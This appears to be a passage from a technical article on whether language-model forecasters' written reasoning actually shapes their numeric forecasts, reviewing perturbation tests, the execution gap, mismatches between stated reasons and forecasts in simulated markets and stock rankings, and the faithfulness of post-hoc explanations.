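| Dataset | MSE with own reasoning | No reasoning | Borrowed reasoning | Reversed conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
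| ETTh1 (hourly electricity data) | 5.88 | +3.2% | +10.9% | +14.1% |
| ETTm2 (15-minute electricity data) | 5.67 | +4.3% | +11.5% | +15.1% |
| Wind (15-minute data) | 1,354 | +6.9% | +17.5% | +22.3% |

The last two columns show that the text influenced the forecasts, because the error changed while the model and the past values stayed the same. Reversed conclusions raised the error more than borrowed reasoning did on all three datasets, which suggests that the meaning of the text affected the forecasts, not merely the presence of a strange passage. Borrowed traces were probably right about some things, such as a daily cycle that the whole dataset shares.

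The developers did not test a paraphrase that kept the original conclusions, which would have shown how much harm rewriting alone does. They also give no margins of error for this test.

They report only the errors, not how far the forecasts moved, but a rough estimate is possible. Let e be the error of the original forecast and δ the shift caused by the new text. The new squared error is

(e + δ)² = e² + 2eδ + δ².

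If the shifts are unrelated to the original errors, the middle term averages zero, and the rise in MSE equals the average of δ². On ETTh1, borrowed reasoning raised the MSE by 0.64, which implies a typical shift of √0.64, or 0.8. The typical error was √5.88, or 2.4, so the forecasts moved by about a third of their usual error, and slightly more when the conclusions were reversed.

The past values and their dates still seem to matter more than the reasoning trace. Leaving the dates out of the prompt raised the MSE by 69% on ETTh1 and 54% on ETTm2, although the developers don't make clear whether they retrained the model for that comparison.

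### Why bad reasoning does more harm than good reasoning does good

Reversing the conclusions in the written reasoning raised the forecast error by 14% to 22%, but omitting the reasoning raised it by only 3% to 7%. A model can rely heavily on its reasoning and still gain little from it, because good reasoning mostly repeats what the data already show.

Let d be the forecast that the data alone would produce, t the value that the trace supports, and w the weight on the trace. The forecast is then

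y = (1 − w) × d + w × t.

Suppose a model would forecast 102.4 from the prices alone, its own trace implies 102.8, and the weight on the trace is 0.5. The forecast is then 102.6. If the share closes at 103, the squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.36 without the trace. If someone reverses the trace so that it implies 101, the forecast falls to 101.7 and the squared error rises to 1.69. The weight is still 0.5, but the reversed trace moves the forecast more than the original did because 101 is much further from 102.4 than 102.8 is.

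Training probably adds to this difference. Time-R1 was rewarded for accurate forecasts that followed its own traces, so it could have learned to rely on them. It was not trained on traces that contradicted the data.

The comparison with no reasoning also differs from the others because it involves two separately trained models. The version without reasoning could learn during training to get more from the data directly. If the developers had deleted the trace from the finished Time-R1, as Sarfati and colleagues did with their event forecaster, the error might have risen by more than 3% to 7%. The 3% to 7% figures estimate how much training a model to reason improves its accuracy, while the other two columns measure how much a model that already reasons depends on the text.

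Time-R1's developers ran none of these tests on exchange rates or NASDAQ stocks, although both were among its nine datasets. The results could be quite different for financial data. Electricity and wind data have cycles that a trace can describe correctly, but the best forecast of a share price may be close to today's price. If so, a confident argument for a rise or a fall will usually push the forecast away from the best one. A model that relies heavily on its trace would then forecast worse, and removing the reasoning could reduce its error.

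Zhang and colleagues ran a more specific test by editing TimeOmni-o1's instructions, because each edit implied which way the forecast should move. The rank correlation between the stated size of the effect and the forecasts was 0.74. But the developers had trained the system's numerical model to use the instructions, and a language model that writes its own numbers has no dedicated link between text and forecast.

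### The execution gap

A model may also correctly explain how an event should change a forecast and then produce a poor number. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting*, Arjun Ashok and colleagues call this the execution gap. They looked for it in 20 tasks from the Context-is-Key benchmark in which text affects a known part of the forecast. In one, a cash machine is empty for ten days. In another, a heat wave raises a city's electricity use to four times its usual level for two hours.

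For each task, the researchers wrote down how the text should affect the forecast and asked five people to check it. At least four of the five agreed every time. The models then had to give their own explanation of the effect before giving their numbers. Three language models judged whether each explanation contained the main points of the verified one, and their majority verdict matched that of human reviewers on 59 of 60 explanations.

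Ashok and colleagues then compared the model's error in the affected part of the forecast with its error when it did not have the text:

improvement = 1 − (CRPS with the text / CRPS without the text).

A model fully succeeded on a task if its explanation was correct and the improvement was at least 50%. A correct explanation with a smaller improvement counted towards the execution gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, with full success on 75% of tasks. Small models more often failed earlier, by giving a wrong explanation. No model reached a 50% improvement after giving a wrong explanation.

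The 75% figure represents 15 successes in 20 tasks, with a statistical uncertainty range of about 53% to 89%. The gap also depends heavily on the threshold. When Ashok and colleagues required an improvement of only 30%, the gap covered 0% to 15% of tasks, depending on the model. When they required 80%, it covered 20% to 55%.

### A correct explanation with the wrong-sized adjustment

Suppose a city normally uses 100 units of electricity at noon, and the text describes a heat wave that will quadruple this. A model forecasts 100 without the text. When given the text, it correctly explains that the value should be multiplied by four. Actual use is 400. The table shows how the test would classify different forecasts after that explanation. For a single forecast with no spread, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

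| Forecast | Multiple actually applied | Error | Improvement | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.5 | 250 | 17% | Execution gap |
| 260 | 2.6 | 140 | 53% | Full success |
| 400 | 4 | 0 | 100% | Full success |
| 700 | 7 | 300 | 0% | Execution gap |

The forecast of 150 is clearly an execution failure, because the model explained the right change but applied far too little of it. The forecast of 260 also contradicts the explanation, but the test counts it as a full success.

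Conversely, a forecast can fail the threshold even though it agrees with the explanation, if the explanation gives only a direction. In one of the traffic tasks, the verified explanation is that road use will be lower than usual on 4 July because it is a public holiday. Suppose usual occupancy is 10%, a model forecasts 9% because of the holiday, and the actual figure is 6%. The adjustment reduces the error from 4 points to 3. This 25% improvement is below the threshold, so the task counts towards the execution gap. The forecast still agrees with the explanation, which doesn't specify how much lower road use will be.

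Ashok and colleagues argue that the models fail because they apply the text poorly, not because they are weak at numerical forecasting. Without the text, the three frontier models had average errors between 0.457 and 0.509, close to the 0.492 of Chronos, a numerical forecasting model. But another numerical model, Lag-Llama, did clearly better, at 0.382. Averages over the whole benchmark also can't show why a model failed on a particular task.

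Small models, at least, seem to have trouble with the numbers themselves. When Qwen2.5-7B used the text to forecast from scratch, its error in the affected part was 0.285. When it used the text to correct Lag-Llama's median forecast instead, the error fell to 0.125. Lag-Llama alone had an error of 0.224, so the small model could use the text to improve a forecast once it had a good starting point.

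A model can succeed on more tasks and still have a larger average error. Gemini 2.5 Pro fully succeeded on fewer tasks than the much smaller Qwen2.5-14B, but on the benchmark's tasks where the text affects only part of the forecast, Gemini's average error in that part was lower (0.112 against 0.162). The count of successes weights every task equally, while a few tasks with very large effects can dominate an average.

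A forecast can also follow its explanation and still be much worse. *World2TS* (2026) describes a model that read about storm damage before forecasting electricity demand. Power cuts plausibly explained why demand had recently been low, but the model wrongly assumed that the effect would continue. Its mean absolute error was 93.1% higher than when it used only the numbers.

Dividends are one of the few cases in finance where we know in advance roughly how much a price should change. If a share closes at 102 and anyone who buys it from tomorrow will not receive a dividend of 3, the price should fall by about 3, other things being equal. A model that explains this and then forecasts 101.5 has adjusted by too little. For most other news, such as the resignation of a chief executive, nobody knows the effect on the price beforehand, so it is hard to test whether a model has adjusted its share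 price forecast by the right amount.

### Explaining first did not improve the forecasts

Ashok and colleagues also compared forecasts on the benchmark with and without the request for an explanation. These are the average errors, on a version of the CRPS that gives extra weight to the affected part of the forecast:

| Model | Forecast only | Explanation, then forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.401 | 0.404 |
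| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.230 | 0.228 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.173 | 0.175 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.271 | 0.272 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.114 | 0.114 |

For all 11 models tested, the difference was within the margin of error. But Nguyen and colleagues found that brief reasoning lowered the error of all four models they tested on Context-is-Key. The two studies must have used different tasks or scoring, because Qwen2.5-7B's direct forecasts had an error of 0.267 in Nguyen and colleagues' test and 0.401 in the 11-model study. Neither study explains the disagreement. Some of the frontier models may also have reasoned internally under both prompts.

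Giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text reduced its error from 0.509 to 0.114. With the text, the error was the same whether or not the model had to write an explanation first.

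## Comparing stated reasons with the forecasts beside them

A researcher needs control over the model's text to edit a reasoning trace, but anyone with the forecasts and written reasons can do a simpler check of whether the two agree. A contradiction shows that the number did not follow from the stated reason, though agreement doesn't prove that the reason produced the number.

### A market in which forecasts set the price

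In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to repeat a laboratory experiment that economists had run with people in 2009. Six agents forecast the price of a good over 50 rounds. In each round, each agent received all past prices and its own past forecasts, wrote 30 to 50 words of reasoning, and gave its forecast. It earned more for smaller errors, and nothing if it missed by 7 euros or more.

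The agents' forecasts largely determined the price. In one type of market, high forecasts raised it, as when traders buy a share they expect to go up:

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + noise.

In the other type, high forecasts lowered it, as when farmers grow more of a crop they expect to sell at a high price:

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + noise.

The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 euros. If every agent forecasts 60, the price in both markets is 60, apart from noise. If every agent forecasts 81, the price is 80 in the first market and 40 in the second.

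| | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High forecasts raise the price | Large swings, which sometimes die down | Large but slower swings, without settling | Settles quickly, slightly above 60 |
| High forecasts lower the price | Settles near 60 in about 10 rounds | About 25 rounds | 10 to 15 rounds |

The agents also followed trends in a similar way to people. In the first type of market, people raised their forecasts by an average of 0.67 euros for each euro the price had just risen, other things being equal. GPT-4's figure was close to this, and GPT-3.5's was higher. In the second type, neither people nor agents followed trends much.

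The resemblance is limited, since the agents' strategies varied less than people's did, and GPT-4's markets did not settle when each agent was given its reasoning from only one earlier round. The results in the table come from agents that were given three earlier rounds, a setting that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose to show because it seemed to match people best. The models' training data may also have included accounts of the 2009 experiment.

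### A lower forecast with an optimistic reason

In one GPT-3.5 market, the price rose in a long bubble, and the agents wrote that the upward trend would continue. In round 38, agent 5 forecast a price above the latest one but below its own previous forecast. In round 39, agent 6 lowered its forecast by 2.5 euros, yet wrote "I predict the market price to rise further in the next period". The price stopped rising. By round 41, most agents still gave optimistic reasons, but their forecasts had begun to fall. Only agent 3 gave a reason consistent with the lower forecasts, saying that prices had decreased slightly.

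Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues think noise from the high temperature setting affected agent 6's number. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. If a token has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). Suppose a model writes that the price will rise, then gives a 90% probability to a digit that fits this statement and 10% to one that contradicts it. At a temperature of 0.3, the 10% shrinks to 0.07%. This market ran at 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

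Noise could plausibly explain a single forecast that contradicts its stated reason. Six agents make 300 forecasts in 50 rounds, so if each forecast had a 1% chance of such a contradiction, there would be a 95% chance of at least one.

Random draws are a weaker explanation for round 41, because they should push some forecasts up and others down, but several optimistic agents began to lower theirs together. They had all seen the same flattening prices, so they may have adjusted their forecasts before changing their written reasoning. Each agent could also see its reasoning from the last three rounds and may have repeated the optimistic wording.

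Agent 6 could not have ended a strong rise alone. If one of the six agents lowers its forecast by 2.5 euros, the price falls by 2.5/6 × 20/21, or about 0.4 euros, which is less than the typical random shock. Agent 6's stated reason and its forecast may not conflict, because a forecast can be below the agent's previous one and still above the latest price. If the latest price was 100 euros and the agent had last forecast 104, a new forecast of 101.5 would still predict a rise.

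Researchers could test the noise explanation by keeping agent 6's prompt and sentence fixed and sampling the number several hundred times. If nearly all the samples were higher than the agent's original number, the original was a stray draw. If most were just as low, the optimistic sentence had little influence. Researchers could also compare reasons and numbers across whole markets. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues examined them only around this one crash, where mismatches are especially likely, so the episode doesn't show how common mismatches are.

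### Earnings forecasts after company announcements

In *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in forecasts by giving GPT-4 Turbo 7,114 earnings announcements from 1,000 companies, along with figures from the companies' accounts. The announcements covered the year before and the year after the model's training data ended in April 2023. For each announcement, the model picked the three most informative sentences, calculated three financial measures, and forecast earnings per share a year ahead.

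To measure the model's attention to narrative, Li and colleagues compared the sentences it picked with the average sentence in the same announcement. It tended to pick sentences that were early, long, readable and slightly negative. Sentences giving management's guidance about the future were 18 percentage points more likely to be picked.

To measure quantitative reasoning, they counted how many of the model's three measures were also among the three that analysts most emphasised for that company. This is really a measure of agreement with analysts. A useful ratio that analysts ignored would not count, while a measure they did use would count even if the model had calculated it wrongly. The average overlap was 1.96 out of 3, and the median was 2. (Li and colleagues also state that there was at least one shared measure in 69.6% of cases, which is too low to fit that average and median. They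 may have meant at least two.)

| Feature of the model's choices | Association with forecast error |
|---|---|
| More measures shared with analysts | Lower error |
| More readable sentences | Lower error |
| More guidance from management | Lower error, but not after adjusting for the announcement as a whole |
| More negative sentences | Higher error |
| Earlier or longer sentences | No clear association |

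The average error was 11.7% of the share price when the model and the analysts had no measures in common, and 6.1% when they had three. But they also shared more measures for large companies that many analysts follow, and forecasts for those companies were more accurate anyway. A one-standard-deviation increase in this overlap was associated with a 16.8% lower error before adjusting for company size and analyst coverage, and a 5.6% lower error after. Li and colleagues do not claim that choosing better measures caused the improvement.

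It is also unclear whether the model used the sentences and measures it picked. Li and colleagues asked it to justify its choices, and words such as "revenue", "growth" and "margin" were prominent in its answers. This is weak evidence because the answers are more text from the same model. A better test would remove a chosen sentence from the announcement, then an unchosen one, and compare how much the forecast changed each time.

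The model's confidence tended to increase with overlap, but it did not systematically fall for announcements made after the training data ended, even though its errors on them were larger.

Li and colleagues combined confidence, overlap and sentence choice into a reliability score from 0 to 7. The average error was about 13% of the share price at the lowest scores and 3% at the highest. They designed the score using patterns in the same forecasts, so it still needs testing on new forecasts.

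These results also cast doubt on the earlier finding by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev that GPT-4 can predict the direction of earnings better than analysts. In Li and colleagues' test, the model's earnings forecasts had the right direction 49.3% of the time, and its answers when asked directly about direction were right 47.7% of the time, compared with 71.1% for analysts. The two studies used different samples, periods and prompts, so this is not an exact replication. Li and colleagues used a simple prompt, while GPT-4 beat the analysts in the earlier study only with a step-by-step prompt.

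### Inferring the weights from the forecasts

A researcher can also work out what a model relied on without reading its reasons. Chen, Green and colleagues did this for GPT-4o by giving it the returns of ten unnamed stocks over 12 weeks and asking it to rank them for the following week. The stocks came from 1,283 online contests in which people had made the same kind of forecast. With 10 as the best rank, the researchers estimated

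rank = a + b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + b₁₂r₁₂ + error,

where r₁ is the latest weekly return, r₂ is the return from the week before, and so on. Each b is the weight that the forecasts put on that week. The table shows the first four weights from the 2024 version of Chen and colleagues' paper. The last column comes from a similar equation for the stocks' actual returns in the following week. Its units differ, so only the signs are comparable.

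| Weekly return | People's rankings | GPT-4o's rankings | Actual next return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest week | 12.62 | 38.84 | 1.15 |
| One week earlier | 2.31 | 2.94 | −3.06 |
| Two weeks earlier | 2.18 | 1.92 | −3.90 |
| Three weeks earlier | 2.58 | 0.87 | −2.80 |

GPT-4o ranked a stock about 3.9 places higher if its latest weekly return was 10 percentage points higher. The latest week had 74% of the total weight in GPT-4o's rankings, compared with 41% in people's. But the latest return had no clear relationship with the next one, and the three returns before it tended to reverse, so GPT-4o's rankings were negatively related to the returns that followed.

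GPT-4o put a similar weight on recent returns whether or not trends continued. Chen and colleagues simulated monthly market returns with different degrees of persistence and asked GPT-4o whether the market would rise or fall. Its weight on the latest month was 6.6 when returns strongly tended to continue and 5.9 when they strongly tended to reverse.

With real market returns, the weight was 9.17. It fell to 7.61 when the prompt suggested applying a suitable model, and to 6.21 when the prompt warned that investors tend to expect recent trends to continue. An instruction to think step by step had only a modest effect, but this was a limited test of written reasoning because the required answer format had fields only for the prediction and the confidence.

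In a separate test of calibration, GPT-4o received up to ten years of a stock's monthly returns, forecast the next return, and gave a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time. Over 485 forecasts, the range contained it only 69.3% of the time, compared with 78.0% for a range based on the stock's own past returns. The actual return was above GPT-4o's range in 19.3% of cases and below it in 11.4%, so the model particularly underestimated large gains. Its average forecast was still too high, at 2.0% a month compared with an actual average of 1.12%. The leading models in the BETA stock test were also too optimistic and predicted moves that were too small.

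The calibration result may not be stable. In the 2024 version, which used almost 10,000 forecasts, the range contained the actual return 76.9% of the time. The ranges based on past returns did about equally well in both versions, so different stocks or months probably don't fully explain the change. Even the lower figure is much better than the 36% that an earlier survey found for finance executives forecasting the market.

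### Checking the weights against stated reasons

Chen and colleagues took a first step towards comparing the weights with the model's stated reasons. They asked GPT-4o to explain each of 438 monthly market forecasts, then had a language model summarise the explanations. According to the summary, the main reason was recent positive returns, which is consistent with the weights. But a summary of all the explanations cannot show whether each one fits its own forecast. On average, the agents in the simulated market also followed trends in both their stated reasons and their forecasts, yet some individual forecasts did not match the reasons given for them.

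A closer comparison would translate each stated reason into the weights it implies. The table does this for three possible reasons.

| Stated reason | Weights it implies | Weights in GPT-4o's stock rankings |
|---|---|---|
| "It did well last week" | Large and positive for the latest week | Match |
| "It has gained steadily for three months" | Similar for all 12 weeks | 74% of the total is on the latest week |
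| "It fell last week and should recover" | Negative for the latest week | Strongly positive |

The second reason would misrepresent what the ranking depends on, though it would be easy to believe because its direction is correct.

These weights are averages over more than 12,000 rankings, so a mismatch in one case doesn't prove that the stated reason is false. The equation also explains only 35% of the variation in GPT-4o's rankings. It explained 84% when Chen and colleagues replaced each return with its rank among the ten stocks, so GPT-4o seems to have compared the stocks with one another. A check on individual reasons should use those ranks too.

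Changing the order of the returns would be a stronger test. Suppose a stock gained 6% in the latest week and 1% in the earliest of the 12 weeks, and GPT-4o ranks it highly because of its "steady gains over three months". A researcher could swap those two returns without changing the 12-week total. If the stated reason is right, the ranking should hardly change, but the estimated weights predict a drop of (38.84 − 1.10) × 0.05, or about 1.9 places. If the stock drops about that far and the model still cites steady gains, its reason does not describe what determined the ranking.

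### Explanations written after the forecast

A written explanation may also come from a system that had no part in making the forecast. *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict next month's returns from 30 measures such as momentum and trading volume. A standard calculation then estimates how much each measure contributed to the predictions, and the language model Qwen3-32B turns these estimates into a narrative.

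Kim, Cho and colleagues varied how much of the analysis they did for the language model. The model listed its claims in a fixed format alongside each narrative, so they could score the narrative on evidence faithfulness, the share of its factual claims that both cited permitted evidence and matched it.

| Information about the past six months | Evidence faithfulness | Correct claims about trends | Correct claims about which measure overtook another |
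|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly figures only | 0.696 | 34.0% | 52.5% |
| Plus calculated changes and trends | 0.903 | 99.0% | 57.3% |
| Plus a list of which measures overtook others | 0.996 | 93.1% | 100% |

The improvement is large and useful to anyone who has to rely on such a narrative. The biggest gains came when a program did the calculations first, which fits the evidence that language models often make calculation mistakes. But XGBoost had already made the return forecasts, so they were the same in every row, with an average information coefficient of 0.036. The language model could have scored 0.996 for describing the supplied figures even if XGBoost's predictions had been random.

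Evidence faithfulness therefore measures only whether the text matches the supplied evidence, not whether any reasoning determined the forecast.

A narrative can also become more appealing without becoming more accurate. Kim and colleagues added descriptions of past periods when the importance of the measures had changed similarly. Evidence faithfulness fell slightly, from 0.996 to 0.989, but the average rating from ten readers rose from 3.16 to 3.62 out of 5. The returns that followed those past periods were not particularly good at predicting the next month's market return. A simple forecast from recent returns had a lower error in six of nine comparisons.

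Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026), in *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, have a language model justify existing forecasts of the NASDAQ-100 index. They rate its explanations close to analysts' own on readability, consistency and persuasiveness. An explanation could do well on all three even if the forecast it supports is bad, and an investor who relied on it could end up worse off.

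### Can a reader predict the model's forecast?

A more demanding test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict a model's forecast. In *XForecast*, Aksu, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave a reader, usually GPT-4, the past values of a series and an explanation of a model's forecast, then asked it to reproduce that forecast. The explanation scored higher the closer the reader's answer was to the model's forecast, whether or not that forecast proved accurate.

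They tested explanations of five forecasting models on three collections of yearly series, which gives 15 comparisons. These are the averages across all 15, on a percentage-based error measure that runs from 0 to 2:

| What the reader received | Average distance from the model's forecast |
|---|---|
| Past values only | 0.484 |
| Past values and an explanation of a random forecast | 0.406 |
| Past values and an explanation of the real forecast | 0.370 |

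Explanations of the real forecast did best in all 15 comparisons, but about two-thirds of the improvement also appeared with explanations of a random forecast. Both kinds of explanation described the trend and the repeating patterns in the past values, which probably helped GPT-4 make a sensible forecast of its own. The improvement specific to the real forecast is 0.036, the difference between the last two rows.

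An explanation could also pass this test just by stating the forecast. Aksu and colleagues guarded against this by having GPT-4 write code that generated a new series to fit the explanation. The forecasting model then forecast the new series, and the reader tried to predict that forecast from the original explanation. The explanation of the real forecast again did best in all 15 comparisons.

In a small study, people predicted the model's forecasts 5% better when they read explanations that had passed both tests, and 11% worse when they read explanations that had failed both.

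Even a perfect score would not show that the forecasts are accurate. If a model always forecasts 104, the explanation "it always forecasts 104" lets a reader predict every answer, however far the price is from 104. The test can still reveal problems that a check against the evidence would miss. Agent 6 was right that the price had been rising, so its sentence would probably have passed an evidence check, but a reader who relied on that sentence would have expected a higher forecast than the agent gave.
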